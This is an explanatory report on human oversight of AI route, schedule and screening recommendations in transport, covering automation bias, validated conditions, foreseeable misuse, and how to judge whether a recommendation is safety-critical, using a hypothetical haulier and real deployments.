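# Safety risks and human oversight of AI recommendations in transport and logistics

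## How AI recommendations are used in transport, and how they can lead to accidents

Transport companies and public authorities use artificial intelligence (AI) to propose routes for trucks, aircraft and ships, match drivers to loads, suggest which train should go first and pick out cargo for inspection. In these uses, a person decides whether to follow the software's advice. Since 2021, the Alaska Airlines dispatchers who guide most of its roughly 1,500 daily flights have used Flyways AI, a program that suggests routes based on air traffic, wind and weather data. According to WLRN's *The FAA wants to reboot the nation's airspace* (2026), the airline credits Flyways with saving roughly a million gallons of fuel a year, and dispatchers still choose the route.

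A *recommendation* is a plan or choice that an AI system proposes and a person can accept, change or reject. The *overseer* is the person whose job is to make that decision, such as a dispatcher or a traffic manager. A recommendation has no effect until someone accepts it, whereas an automatic action takes effect unless someone stops it. For example, if a dispatcher leaves the desk for an hour, vehicles assigned to recommended trips wait in the yard, while those assigned to automated trips leave.

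Most wrong recommendations only cost money, but some are dangerous. *Understanding AI Risks in Transportation*, a white paper for the US Department of Transportation (Yu, Hulse and Irshad, 2024), defines a hazard as a condition that could lead to harm, and risk as the combination of a harmful event's probability and severity. A *hazardous recommendation* is therefore one that could lead to injury, death or serious damage if someone follows it. Yu and colleagues also observe that when people and software share a task, the hazards of each remain and their interaction creates a new class of hazards. They don't conclude that shared work is more dangerous overall, since each can sometimes make up for the other's weaknesses.

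### What the systems recommend

Truck routing is probably the most familiar kind of AI recommendation in transport. Datatruck (2026), an American seller of dispatch software, describes a typical arrangement in a press release. When a carrier enters a load, the program shows up to three routes, each with its tolls, fuel cost and projected profit, and the dispatcher assigns one to the driver. The program accounts for vehicle class and number of axles when it calculates the routes, but the figures it shows are all financial, so the dispatcher has to check elsewhere whether a route suits a tanker in bad weather.

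Load planning determines which goods travel together and in which vehicle. CEVA Logistics uses an AI dispatching tool at more than 40 US sites, with fewer routes, higher cargo volumes and a 40% gain in planning productivity, according to *AI and digitalisation buy time in trucking*, a news item from IRU, the world road transport organisation. Fuller trucks are good for business, but they leave less margin for error when a weight in the booking data is wrong.

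AI scheduling tools help decide who drives or flies. FleetOwner's *Trucking Tech Today* describes PCS Software's Cortex, which helps dispatchers weigh combinations of loads, drivers and routes up to 30 days ahead. *Jeppesen ForeFlight Expands AI Into Airline Operations* (Ryan, 2026) reports on AI agents that recommend crew schedules, with reasons, for airline staff to act on. The obvious danger is fatigue, because a roster can satisfy every rule on working hours and still put a tired person in charge of a vehicle at four in the morning.

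German rail dispatchers already receive AI advice on decisions such as which of two trains should use a track first. In the US, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has ordered a system called SMART to advise its traffic managers, who adjust routes and schedules across a whole region so that too many aircraft don't arrive in one place at once. KUNR's *Do AI and air traffic control mix?* (2026) explains that air traffic controllers will continue to keep aircraft apart. At sea, where there is more time to decide, software proposes a course and speed based on wind and wave forecasts, and the ship's master makes the decision. OECD's *AI in mobility* describes a broader system that coordinates freight transport by sea, rail and road and routes shipments around disruptions.

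Choosing which cargo to inspect is different, because the AI's output is a ranking and doesn't move any vehicle. Lithuanian customs uses a system called DIRVA to analyse X-ray images of trucks and railway wagons, about 1,000 a day when all border posts are open. For each image, DIRVA checks the quality, identifies the type of vehicle, reads its number, finds the matching customs declaration and gives a risk score as a percentage, with a box around anything suspicious. An analyst always decides whether to open the wagon, according to *Smarter Screening*, a World Trade Organization case study. Analysts have up to 30 minutes to check a whole train, which can have about 60 wagons.

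When an AI system ranks items for attention, it also implies that the rest can be left alone. In shipping, this can lead to fires if the system misses dangerous cargo. Misdeclared dangerous goods account for more than a quarter of cargo-related incidents, according to The Maritime Executive's *World Shipping Council launches cargo safety program to prevent fires*. The council's tool scans millions of bookings for signs of such goods, and shipping lines review the alerts. If the tool misses a container, the shipping lines get no alert to review.

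### Where the recommendations come from

Optimisation produces many of the routes and schedules. The programmer defines a quantity to minimise, such as minutes plus fuel plus tolls, and a set of constraints, such as the vehicle's height or the driver's permitted hours. A program called a solver then searches the plans that satisfy the constraints for the one with the lowest total it can find. Factors left out of both the total and the constraints do not affect the result. The mapping company HERE Technologies has spent ten years on a solver for delivery tours, and recently made it account for traffic through the day, because a van delivers fewer orders at nine in the morning than at one in the afternoon. Even so, a plan that is perfect at six can be out of date by nine, as the company's Bart Coppelmans acknowledges in FreightWaves' *How HERE boosts AI route optimization with a reasoning layer*.

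Machine learning is used to estimate values that nobody can specify in advance, such as the travel time on a wet Friday afternoon. In conventional software, people write the rules and the computer applies them to data. *White paper AI in logistics*, by Murrenhoff, Bedarf and colleagues, describes the most common form of machine learning, in which the computer receives many sample inputs with the correct results, fits a model that turns one into the other, and applies that model to new inputs. DIRVA relies mainly on learning from examples. Problems can arise when a new input resembles none of the samples. For demand forecasting, the OECD lists dependence on good historical data and unpredictable outside events among the known difficulties.

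Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, are newer to this work and mostly handle text and explanations. Cathay Cargo uses AI-assisted language analysis to judge descriptions of goods in context rather than just match keywords, and the screen shows staff why the system flagged a shipment, according to AviationPros' *Cathay Cargo Introduces AI-Assisted Screening for Trade Compliance*. HERE has a prototype that explains a plan to the dispatcher, including why an order is unassigned or why two trucks are going down the same street. It also suggests fixes, such as adding vehicles or loosening a constraint. Loosening a tunnel restriction for a tanker is dangerous, but the suggestion could read as smoothly as a harmless one to loosen a delivery window. Coppelmans also warns that general-purpose language models often get places wrong when asked about locations along a route. HERE sells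 a remedy for this, so it has a commercial interest in the warning.

### How much the company hands over

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) sorts AI on a scale from Level 0 to Level 3 by the relationship between the system and its human user. EASA's longer 2024 concept paper splits each of Levels 1 to 3 in two, according to the system's function and how much authority the person keeps. Road hauliers are not required to use the scale, but it fits a truck dispatcher's work reasonably well.

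| Level | What the system does | Authority of the person | A truck planner at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information, with no link to a decision | No direct user | Compiles statistics on past trips |
| 1A | Helps a person to gather and analyse information | Full | Shows expected travel times |
| 1B | Helps a person to decide | Full | Proposes a route for a dispatcher to approve |
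| 2A | Acts automatically under a person's direction | Full | Sends out routes, each of which the dispatcher can check and stop |
| 2B | Decides and acts automatically under supervision | Partial | Settles some trips by itself while the dispatcher watches |
| 3A | Decides and acts, and alerts a person when needed | Limited | Runs the dispatch desk and calls someone if a problem appears |
| 3B | Decides and acts without supervision | None | Runs the dispatch desk alone |

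AI recommendations belong at Level 1B, whether the person chooses from a long list or gets a single suggestion to confirm or amend.

A system can easily cross into Level 2 without anyone noticing. In Truck News' *AI seen as a bionic arm for fleets to cut waste* (2026), Bill Cain of the software company Trimble describes dispatch screens on which red and yellow items need attention while routine ones go forward with less manual intervention. If routine items come to need no intervention, the software is deciding those trips and no one is effectively overseeing them. EASA's concept paper guards against this by classifying a system at the highest level its full capability reaches, and applicants should assume the higher level when in doubt. On that reading, planning software with an automatic-approval setting counts as Level 2 even at a company that never switches the setting on.

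"Full authority" in the table also doesn't indicate how well people use that authority. EASA warns that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and that operators may trust a system's outputs too much or too little.

### An illustrative haulier

A hypothetical haulier carries fuel in tankers and bulky goods in high trailers. The figures here are assumed. An AI planner recommends routes for 400 tanker and high-vehicle trips a day, 250 days a year, or 100,000 trips a year. Two dispatchers, each working seven hours a day, approve the routes.

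Fourteen hours of work across 400 trips gives the dispatchers 2.1 minutes a trip, if they do nothing else and take no phone calls. The Lithuanian analysts have half a minute a wagon, if one person handles a whole train. It is also hard to stay alert for rare faults. A fault that affects one trip in 10,000 would turn up ten times a year, or about five times for each dispatcher, with some 10,000 sound recommendations in between.

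Besides the dispatchers, who are the overseers, four parties are involved in these trips. The *provider* builds and updates the planner. The *operating company*, here the haulier, buys it, enters the vehicle data and decides which trips to use it for. The *front-line workers* are the drivers, who carry out the plan and are in the vehicle if it goes wrong; elsewhere they are pilots, train drivers or ships' officers. The *regulator* sets the rules and checks that companies follow them. Yu and colleagues advise settling who is responsible for a system, who will use it and how, and which rules apply before anyone builds or deploys it. This is worth doing because the parties know different things. For example, the provider may not know that the haulier has bought taller trailers, while the dispatchers, who do know, have probably never seen the provider's test results.

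### One bad recommendation, from data to accident

On a stormy afternoon, one of the high trailers has to return to the depot empty. It can take an exposed viaduct or a longer inland road.

1. **Data.** At two o'clock the operator of the viaduct bars high vehicles because of the gusts and posts a notice on its website. The planner's map feed doesn't include such notices. It does include traffic speeds, and traffic on the viaduct is moving unusually well, because other hauliers have already turned their trucks away.
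2. **Model.** The travel-time model learned from years of ordinary days, on which light traffic meant a good road. It predicts 70 minutes over the viaduct and 95 inland. Wind is neither in the solver's cost nor in its constraints, so the planner recommends the viaduct.
3. **Overseer.** The dispatcher sees a map, an arrival time and a fuel cost, with no warning. The planner has been right all day and the storm has left a queue of trips to approve. The dispatcher accepts the route within ten seconds.
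4. **Driver.** The route appears on the screen in the cab, and the driver takes it for a plan that a colleague has checked. The driver can feel the wind and could still refuse. That makes the driver a *downstream barrier*, a safeguard that still stands between a bad recommendation and an accident after the overseer has accepted it. But the warning sign stands beyond the last junction, and a long trailer can't turn round there.
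5. **Accident.** Halfway across, a gust tips the empty trailer onto a car in the next lane.

One cause of harm here was that the planner was wrong because the situation was dangerous. The storm produced both the gusts that made the viaduct unsafe and the light traffic that led the planner to recommend it. Average accuracy hides this kind of error. If ten of a planner's 100,000 trips a year run into such a closure and it gets all ten wrong, its overall accuracy can still be 99.99%.

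The haulier was also using the planner outside its *validated conditions*, the range of vehicles, places, weather, data and workload in which tests have shown it to perform adequately. Suppose the provider had tested it with standard trailers in ordinary weather, but the haulier used it for high trailers all year round. During the storm, nothing on the screen showed that the planner was outside its validated conditions.

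Accidents can also come from *over-reliance*, which means following or trusting a system more than its accuracy justifies. The dispatcher showed *automation bias*, a well-studied tendency to accept automated advice without checking it. Approving the viaduct on wrong advice was a commission error, and failing to look for a wind warning because the planner had raised none was an omission error. The driver in turn relied on the dispatcher, so two people appeared to have checked the route when neither had.

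More attention alone might not have saved the trailer. A dispatcher who spent the full two minutes studying the planner's map would have seen an open road and fast traffic, because the map has the same gap as the recommendation. The dispatcher needed an *independent check*, a test that does not use the data or method that produced the recommendation. The notice on the viaduct operator's website would have provided one, and reading it takes perhaps a minute, about half the time the dispatcher has for the trip.

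## Stating the intended use, the validated conditions and the foreseeable misuse

The dispatcher who approved the route over the viaduct broke no rule, because the haulier had never written down which vehicles and weather the planner was meant for. Before the first live trip, a company needs a written statement of the intended use, a table of the validated conditions, and a list of the ways its staff will probably stray from both.

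### The intended-use statement

The *intended use* is the task, users and setting for which the provider says it made the system. The EU's AI Act calls almost the same idea the "intended purpose". The definition on the European Commission's *Article 3* page includes the context and conditions that the provider specifies in its instructions, technical documents and sales material. A brochure that promises routes for any truck in any weather therefore helps define the intended purpose, and the haulier should keep a copy.

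A provider writes its statement of intended use for all its customers, so the haulier also needs a narrower one of its own. EASA's concept paper, although written for aviation, is a usable model. The applicant lists every end user, with their role, responsibilities and expected training, and the main tasks each carries out with the system. EASA wants these tasks described at the level where the person interacts with the system. A dispatcher's list would therefore include "choose a route for this trip" but not "estimate the travel time", which the planning software does internally.

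*Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2025), a paper on how to meet EASA's objectives, also includes a description of how people do the work today and why it should change. This description is easy to skip, but it matters because experienced dispatchers do things that no procedure mentions, such as ringing the viaduct operator on a windy afternoon. Those calls will stop if the planner takes over choosing the route and nobody has recorded that dispatchers make them.

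The statement itself can fit on one page. For the haulier, with assumed figures, it might read:

> The planner proposes a route and a departure time for each fuel-tanker and high-trailer trip from the haulier's depot. It does not advise on whether a load is safe to move or a driver is fit to drive. Only two dispatchers use it, both of whom have passed the haulier's course on the planner and know the region's restricted roads. The dispatcher accepts, changes or rejects every route, and drivers receive the approved routes. The planner works up to 12 hours ahead, but the dispatcher approves a route no more than 30 minutes before departure. The planner needs the loaded height and weight, cargo class, bridge and tunnel restrictions, road closures and current traffic speeds. If any of these is missing or out of date, it gives no route and the dispatcher plans the trip by hand. The dispatcher checks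 for wind warnings separately until the planner has a feed for them. The intended use excludes vehicles whose loaded height nobody has measured, dangerous goods other than petrol and diesel, automatic approval, new routes for a vehicle already on the road, and delivery deadlines or driver ratings based on predicted arrival times.

The time horizon matters because road conditions can change between approval and departure. The viaduct closed to high vehicles at two o'clock, so a route that a dispatcher had soundly approved at one for a trip at three would have been dangerous by the time the driver left. Under the 30-minute limit, the dispatcher would have had to check the route again.

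An exclusion works only if someone can tell when it applies. "Not for use in unsafe conditions" is useless because it relies on the dispatcher to know that conditions are unsafe, and on the day of the storm the dispatcher didn't. "Not for use with vehicles whose loaded height has not been measured" is better because the dispatcher can check whether a measurement exists.

### Limits for the whole planner and for its learned part

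EASA has two terms for the conditions in which a system should work. The *operational domain* applies to the whole system and covers things like geography, weather and operating limits. The *operational design domain* applies only to the component trained on data. It is more detailed because engineers use it to choose the training data and later to monitor the data the component receives in service. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework* points out that the car industry uses "operational design domain" for the whole system, so a haulier who sees the term in a provider's document should ask which meaning applies.

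The haulier's whole system is the planner, including its map, solver and screen, and the learned component is the model that predicts travel times. A gust limit makes sense for the planner, but it can't be a range for the model's inputs because wind isn't one of them. The engineers can instead count how many of the training trips took place in strong wind. If hardly any did, the model's predictions for windy days are guesses, even when the traffic figures look ordinary.

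*Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework* describes a way to write such domains down. Developers list the attributes of the surroundings that could affect the system, grouped into scenery, environment and moving objects, and state which values of each the domain includes and excludes. The paper applies this method to software that helps aircraft avoid collisions and produces a more detailed design domain than earlier attempts did. Completeness is harder to achieve than detail, because a long table can still omit an attribute that matters for safety, such as wind.

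The table below does the same for the haulier, again with assumed values. Suppose that, since the accident, the provider has added closure notices to the map feed and tested the planner with trailers up to 4.8 metres high.

| Condition | Limit for the whole planner | Data behind the travel-time model | How the haulier notices a departure | Software block or instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle height | Up to 4.8 m, with load | Trips by lorries up to 4.8 m; height is not an input | A gauge at the depot gate measures every loaded vehicle | Block: no route without a measured height |
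| Cargo class | No dangerous goods except petrol and diesel | Trips with fuel and with dry goods; cargo is not an input | The order shows the UN number, a four-digit code for the substance | Block: the planner refuses any other number |
| Region | Roads with a recorded clearance and tunnel category | Roads with at least 200 past trips | The planner checks each stretch of road against both lists | Block if the clearance or category is missing; a warning if past trips are few |
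| Age of map data | Restrictions under 7 days old, closures under 15 minutes | Traffic speeds under 5 minutes old | Each feed has a time stamp | Block |
| Weather | Gusts up to 70 km/h, or 50 km/h for an empty high trailer | Ordinary weather; wind is not an input | The dispatcher reads the forecast and the bridge operators' websites every hour | Instruction, until the provider connects a feed of warnings |
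| Workload | Up to 30 approvals an hour for each dispatcher | Does not apply | A counter on the screen, which a supervisor also sees | Instruction: the supervisor finds help or delays trips |

The weather row has two gust limits because wind topples an empty high trailer more easily than a full one. EASA allows the permitted range of one condition to depend on the value of another. If a table sets the limits in each row independently, they will be too strict for some trips and too lax for others.

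A time stamp shows when the provider sent the data, which may be years after anyone measured the bridge. If a road crew has resurfaced the road underneath since the measurement, the true clearance is a few centimetres less than the figure in the file, even if the file is new. The haulier should ask for survey dates, at least for bridges where the margin is small.

The workload row shows a problem even if the planner makes no errors. Each of the two dispatchers approves 200 trips in a seven-hour working day, an average of about 29 an hour. The limit is 30 an hour, so they will exceed it on any busy afternoon. The haulier therefore has to hire more dispatchers, cut the number of trips or show by testing that a higher limit is safe.

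A storm makes it harder to follow the instructions that two of the rows rely on. The person who should notice both departures has the least time to do so, because the hourly check of the websites competes with a growing queue of approvals. Connecting the warning feed is therefore the most urgent improvement. Software can also be designed to detect unfamiliar inputs, but that needs separate testing.

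### A method for finding foreseeable misuse

*Foreseeable misuse* is use outside the intended use that one can expect from ordinary human behaviour, and it need not be malicious or foolish. Article 3(13) of the AI Act defines it similarly and adds misuse that may come from interaction with other systems, including other AI. The test in the European Commission's text of Recital 65 is whether a use could result from "readily predictable human behaviour", given the particular system's characteristics and use.

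The term "foreseeable misuse" is familiar from ISO 12100, the general international standard for machinery safety, which requires designers to consider carelessness, pressure to keep a machine running, and people taking the easiest way to do a task. ISO 21448, which deals with road vehicle functions that can cause harm while working exactly as designed, also covers foreseeable misuse. Its guidance traces misuse back to what a person perceived, judged or did. Neither standard is about dispatch software, but the same approach applies to it.

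The haulier can adapt it in a meeting of a couple of hours. The people in the room should include a dispatcher, a driver and a manager, since EASA also expects developers to involve representatives of the end users and document it. For each kind of user, the group asks what haste, habit, cost or convenience would lead that person to do. It helps to ask what colleagues would do, because few people volunteer their own shortcuts in front of a manager. The result might look like this:

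| User | Haste | Habit | Cost | Convenience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dispatcher | Approves a queue of routes without opening the map | Stops checking roads that have never caused trouble | Takes the toll-free route and doesn't look at why it is empty | Leaves the default height in place to avoid a call to the yard |
| Driver | Treats the predicted arrival time as a deadline | Follows the phone app that works well in the family car | Uses a free car app when the lorry version needs a subscription | Skips the height check after adding to the load |
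| Manager | Puts new trailers on the planner before anyone has tested them | Extends the planner to another region because it worked in this one | Cuts a dispatcher's shift because the planner is usually right | Rates drivers by the arrival times, since the figures are already there |

For each entry, the group then writes down the worst realistic result and the safeguard that would prevent it. Some entries will turn out to be harmless. Others will have only an instruction that the group has just agreed people will ignore, and the money should be spent on those.

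The method finds only the misuse that participants can imagine, and they may not imagine much. Near-miss reports and the planner's logs can add to the list. For example, if a third of the vehicles in the system are listed as exactly 4.0 metres high, someone has been accepting the default height instead of entering the real one.

### Lorries that follow car navigation

The best-documented misuse is truck drivers following navigation made for cars. As the table shows, both cost and habit make it predictable. This is an easy test of the method, because the misuse is already well known in the industry.

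*Understanding "Death by GPS"* (Lin, Kuehl and colleagues, 2017) is the classic study of accidents linked to navigation devices. The researchers found no official database of these accidents, so they used news reports, a technique borrowed from public health research. They searched a news archive for English-language stories from 2010 onwards and found 408 relevant articles. Removing opinion columns and repeat reports of the same event left 158 incidents. Two researchers trained in both geography and computing then classified the incidents, and they agreed well on a shared sample of 40.

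Lin and colleagues counted 52 deaths, in 45 incidents according to their text and 44 according to their table. Ninety of the 158 incidents were crashes, and 51 of those involved only one vehicle. The most common technological cause was missing or incorrect information about a road on the map. This contributed to 64 incidents, 53% of those where the researchers could identify a technological cause. In 17 of the 64, the missing or incorrect information was the clearance height. This kind of map error affected trucks more than other vehicles.

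These figures can't show how often navigation leads to accidents. Newspapers prefer fatal and unusual stories, 97% of the articles came from five English-speaking countries, and nobody knows how many incidents went unreported. The devices also date from a decade ago. The study does establish the mechanism, which is that a road can be mapped in exactly the right place and still be wrong for the vehicle. Lin and colleagues concluded that map companies might withhold roads until they have good data on surface and clearance, and that routing software should take the type of vehicle into account. The haulier's block on roads without a recorded clearance follows the same reasoning.

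Network Rail's *Mind the height* (2026) reports 1,706 strikes on British railway bridges in 2025/26, or about one every five hours. They caused 185,319 minutes of delay and cost around £13.25 million in delays, cancellations and repairs. One bridge, on the A5 at Hinckley, was struck 26 times.

Whether bridge strikes are falling depends on the starting year. Business Motoring's *Fleet operators warned as bridge strikes peak in October* reports a fall of about 18%, from 2,039 in 2017 to 1,666 in the year to March 2025. But Motor Transport gives 1,700 for 2000/01 and an average of 1,692 a year over the next 25 years, which suggests that 2017 was a bad year. The latest total is six more than the 2000/01 total.

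Network Rail's totals don't show how many of these drivers were using car navigation, but they fit a wider pattern of skipped checks. According to Business Motoring, Network Rail's research found that 43% of lorry drivers admitted to not measuring their vehicle before setting off, and 52% did not consider low bridges when planning a route. Better navigation would help the second group but not the first, because software for lorries relies on the height that the driver enters.

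That height can also change from one trip to the next. Network Rail says two-thirds of strikes on its bridges involve loads on open trailers, where the top of the load may be higher than the vehicle. A planner that takes the height from the vehicle's registration papers would miss this extra height, so the haulier's table calls for a gauge at the gate, after loading.

### Arrival times that become targets

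A predicted arrival time is meant to tell a customer when to open the gate. Because the planner already produces one for every trip, a manager who needs a way to compare drivers can use it for that too. Listing the predicted and actual arrival times together in a monthly report is enough to pressure drivers to hurry, even if no one has decided that they should.

Suppose the planner predicts 75 minutes for a 100-kilometre trip, an average of 80 km/h, and the driver loses ten minutes at the loading bay. To arrive on time, the driver would have to average 92 km/h, but speed limiters hold heavy lorries in the EU to 90 km/h. The driver then has to make up time in other ways, such as driving faster through bends and villages or taking a shorter break. If the prediction is a median, half of all trips take longer than predicted, so half of the drivers will be "late" even when everyone drives sensibly.

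The problem can also get worse over time. When drivers hurry, the travel-time model learns from their faster trips and predicts shorter times for later ones. The system is then in effect recommending a speed as well as a route, and nobody has tested that speed for safety.

The haulier can easily fix this by giving customers a time window, such as 14:10 to 14:50, and keeping the predictions out of any report that names a driver. The intended-use statement already excludes driver ratings, but managers won't have to remember that if they never receive the data.

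### Chatbots as a source of dangerous-goods rules

A dispatcher who has a question about tunnels before sending out a tanker can ring the company's safety adviser, search a long legal text or ask a general chatbot. The chatbot takes ten seconds, so a dispatcher may well choose it for convenience or because they are in a hurry. Its answer will usually be fluent and often correct.

The right answer may depend on something the dispatcher left out. Under ADR, the European agreement on carrying dangerous goods by road, a tanker of petrol may not use a category D tunnel, but a lorry carrying the same petrol in drums may. The question "Can petrol go through a category D tunnel?" therefore has two correct answers, and one of them is dangerous for this haulier. A strong chatbot will probably explain the difference, but the dispatcher still has to read past the first line. The agreement also changes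 every two years, so an answer can be out of date.

If the dispatcher reads "yes" and marks the tunnel as permitted in the planner, the solver uses the chatbot's answer as a fact and proposes a route through the tunnel. The route screen does not show where the permission came from. This is the interaction between AI systems that Article 3(13) mentions, and it can happen without a technical connection because a person copies the answer from one system to the other.

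Making the official answer quicker to reach is better than banning chatbots, which would be hard to enforce because every dispatcher has a phone. The planner already has the UN number and the type of vehicle, so it can look up the tunnel categories in a table that the safety adviser maintains. The dispatcher then has no reason to ask a chatbot and, if only the adviser can edit the table, nowhere to enter its answer.

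### The user's fault, or the designer's?

Many people would blame only the driver for taking a 4.8-metre trailer under a 4.5-metre bridge. The sign is there, the driver has a licence, and nobody claimed the app was for lorries. Designers also can't prevent every misuse, and people who expect the software to catch their mistakes may stop looking for them. The Swiss National Science Foundation's *Preventing GPS-caused traffic chaos* describes cars and delivery trucks that keep getting stuck on a steep gravel road closed to vehicles, and favours giving drivers more personal responsibility.

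Safety engineers usually reply that measures to reduce risk have an order of priority. Under ISO 12100, designers first remove the hazard by design where they can, then add guards and other protective measures, and finally use warnings and instructions for the remaining risk. Warnings come last because they work only if someone reads, understands and acts on them every time. Lin and colleagues note that blanket warnings, such as the reminder to pay attention that navigation devices give when they switch on, are known to be ineffective.

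The European Commission's text of *Article 9* follows much the same order. Providers of high-risk AI systems must eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as is technically feasible, then add controls for what remains, and provide information and, where appropriate, training. They must also evaluate the risks that may arise from foreseeable misuse. The drafting is a little untidy, as one paragraph ties the required measures to risks that arise in intended use, while a later one refers to all the risks the provider has evaluated. Recital 65 supports the wider reading, since it also calls for measures against foreseeable misuse. Providers need not offer extra training to deal with misuse, although the recital encourages them to consider it, so in practice much of that training will fall to the haulier.

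Under the European Commission's text of *Article 13*, the provider must also give customers instructions for use that state the system's intended purpose, its tested accuracy, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that may affect that accuracy. The instructions must describe circumstances, including foreseeable misuse, that may lead to health and safety risks and, when appropriate, specify the input data. These duties start on 2 December 2027 for high-risk systems in Annex III of the Act and on 2 August 2028 for those in Annex I, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 13*. Whether a route planner counts as high-risk is a separate legal question. A haulier can already require the same information in its purchase contract, and a provider that can't supply it has probably not done the tests.

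The bridge figures give the engineers some support. The yearly total is about the same as in 2000/01 despite decades of signs and campaigns, although traffic has changed since then and the total might otherwise have been higher. Nation.Cymru's *Vehicles hit railway bridges 72 times across Wales and the borders* describes two responses by Network Rail. At Caersws, where vehicles hit the bridge five times in a year, it renewed the warning signs and chevrons. At Bishton Road in Newport, it worked with the council to put height barriers on both approaches to stop overheight vehicles from reaching the bridge. The article gives no before-and-after count for either site, but the barriers offer an alternative that doesn't depend on drivers reading a sign.

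Blame is a separate question from prevention. A court may find the driver at fault, but the haulier may still be able to prevent the next bridge strike more cheaply and reliably than the next driver can. The objection is strongest where only the person on the spot has the relevant knowledge. Planning software cannot detect that a strap has come loose, for example, so the driver must remain responsible for checking the load. The objection is weakest where the software already has the information the user forgot, such as the heights of the trailer and the bridge. There is then no good reason to leave the comparison to a tired driver.

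Blocking routes also leads to misuse. A dispatcher who gets no route for a 4.9-metre trailer can enter 4.8 and try again, and someone will do this on a busy evening. The gauge at the gate should therefore send its reading directly to the planner, and only a supervisor should be able to change that reading, after a second measurement.

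## Deciding whether a recommendation is safety-critical

The blocks, gauges and warning feeds in the haulier's table cost money and slow people down, so the haulier needs to know which recommendations justify them. A recommendation is *safety-critical* if following it when it is wrong could kill or seriously injure someone, and nothing else would reliably prevent that in time. One piece of software can give both critical and harmless advice, so a company should classify each type of recommendation separately rather than whole products.

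### A screening test

For each type of recommendation, assume that the advice is wrong and that the overseer has accepted it. Then ask:

1. How bad is the worst realistic outcome?
2. How long do people have to notice the mistake before it is too late to prevent the accident?
3. Can someone undo the action, and until when?
4. Which downstream barriers remain, and would they still work if the data behind the recommendation were wrong?

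A recommendation is not safety-critical if the worst outcome is a late or expensive delivery. If someone could die, it is safety-critical unless people would normally notice a bad recommendation and reverse it in time, or a barrier that doesn't depend on the recommendation would stop the accident. Doubtful cases are best treated as critical, because a false alarm at this stage adds only a few days of analysis.

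The test doesn't count the overseer as a barrier because its result determines how carefully the overseer has to check, so assuming careful checking from the start would be circular. The test also leaves out how often the advice is wrong, because the only figure available before the system is tested is usually the provider's average accuracy, which can hide the errors that matter most here. The fourth question keeps the list manageable, even though almost any mistake in transport could conceivably kill someone, because reliable barriers stop many dangerous mistakes.

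Suppose the haulier also has software that proposes the order of deliveries and the drivers' shifts. The results for three recommendations might be:

| | Tanker route | Delivery order | Driver's shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst realistic outcome | Fire in a tunnel, with many deaths | Late goods | A driver falls asleep at the wheel and kills several people |
| Time to notice | Up to an hour on the road, but only seconds once the tunnel sign is in view | Hours | Days before the shift, very little during it |
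| Can someone undo it? | Until the last junction | Yes, with a phone call | Until the shift starts; a tired driver can stop, but needs hours of sleep to recover |
| Remaining barriers | Road signs and the driver | The driver and the customer | Limits on driving time, and the driver |
| Result | Safety-critical | Not safety-critical, with an exception | Safety-critical |

The exception for delivery order exists because unloading shifts the weight in the trailer. Goods usually come off the back first, so after two stops the remaining load can sit at the front and overload the lorry's drive axle. The order also determines when a high trailer runs empty, and the one that the gust tipped over on the viaduct was empty. The haulier can deal with both risks by checking the axle loads after each stop and treating each leg of the trip as a separate route recommendation.

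The shift is the hardest to judge because it has a barrier independent of the software, but that barrier covers only part of the risk. Under EU rules, a lorry driver may normally drive for nine hours a day and must take a 45-minute break after four and a half hours, and a device in the cab records the time. This catches shifts that are too long, but does much less about a legal shift that runs through the night after the driver has slept badly during the day. The only barrier left is then the driver, and tired people are poor at judging how tired they are.

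### Train orders and unopened containers

Advice to train dispatchers is usually less dangerous than it seems. DB InfraGO, which runs most of Germany's rail network, uses the ADA-PMB system on busy lines around Frankfurt, between Munich and Lindau, between Stuttgart and Plochingen, and in North Rhine-Westphalia. According to Trackopedia's *DB InfraGO deploys AI-based scheduling assistant ADA-PMB*, the system combines optimisation, rules of thumb and machine learning, accounts for line closures and maintenance, and produces new recommendations every minute for resolving conflicts between trains. The dispatcher or service controller makes the final decision and remains responsible for the safety check.

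If ADA-PMB wrongly proposes sending two trains onto the same stretch of track, the signalling still prevents the conflict. Equipment called an *interlocking* connects the signals and points so that a signal can't show "proceed" for a route that conflicts with another train's. It works from the state of the track, not from ADA-PMB's plan, so a bad recommendation normally causes a delay rather than a collision. Advice on the order of trains is therefore not safety-critical while the interlocking is in control.

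Staff can override that protection, and sometimes have to when equipment fails. At Bad Aibling in Bavaria in 2016, a signaller used a special signal to let a train onto a single track while another was coming the other way, and twelve people died. AI played no part in that accident, but it shows why DB InfraGO should screen ADA-PMB's advice separately for periods when staff bypass the interlocking. DB InfraGO should also repeat the screening when the system changes. For example, Trackopedia reports that ADA-PMB is to be part of the dispatchers' workstations by the end of 2027, with digital messages replacing telephone calls. This could remove a check, because a call gives a second person the chance to object.

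AI screening of container bookings for misdeclared goods, as in the World Shipping Council's programme, is more dangerous than it seems. A false alert is unlikely to hurt anyone, but a missed one can contribute to a container of misdeclared goods going uninspected.

Suppose a tool checks a million bookings, 1,000 of which are for containers with hidden dangerous goods. It flags 10,000 bookings, including 800 of the 1,000. That is far better than opening 10,000 containers at random, which would find about ten. But the other 200 dangerous containers go on board, and nobody has a particular reason to open them.

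A missed container is safety-critical by the four questions. It can start a fire at sea, the crew may notice nothing until there is smoke, and nobody can remove it once the ship has sailed. The remaining barriers are weak because they depend on the same false declaration. Planners place dangerous goods away from heat and the crew's quarters, and firefighters choose their method according to the substance, but both need to know what is in the container.

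The tool still makes shipping safer if the lines keep doing their existing inspections. The risk is that a line treats the lack of an alert as clearance and cuts its random inspections to save money.

### EASA's rule on verified outputs

In a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities in September 2026, EASA proposed that the evidence required for an AI system should be proportional to the risk and to how much people rely on the system. Approved aviation organisations that fully and independently verify a tool's outputs may not need to have the tool *qualified*, meaning formally shown to be dependable enough for its task. If they rely on an output in a safety-related activity without such verification, the tool must be qualified to a level that matches the risk.

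The rule is useful outside aviation too, but "fully" and "independently" are strict requirements. The haulier's dispatchers look at every route, but only on the planner's own map, so their check is neither full nor independent. A small program could do better by comparing every route with the official lists of bridge heights, tunnel categories and closures. The lists would have to come directly from the road authorities for the check to be independent, and the check would also have to cover wind to be full.

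Such a program would itself be safety-critical, so the haulier would have to test it thoroughly. This is still worthwhile, because comparing a trailer's height with a bridge's is far simpler than predicting traffic and finding the best route.

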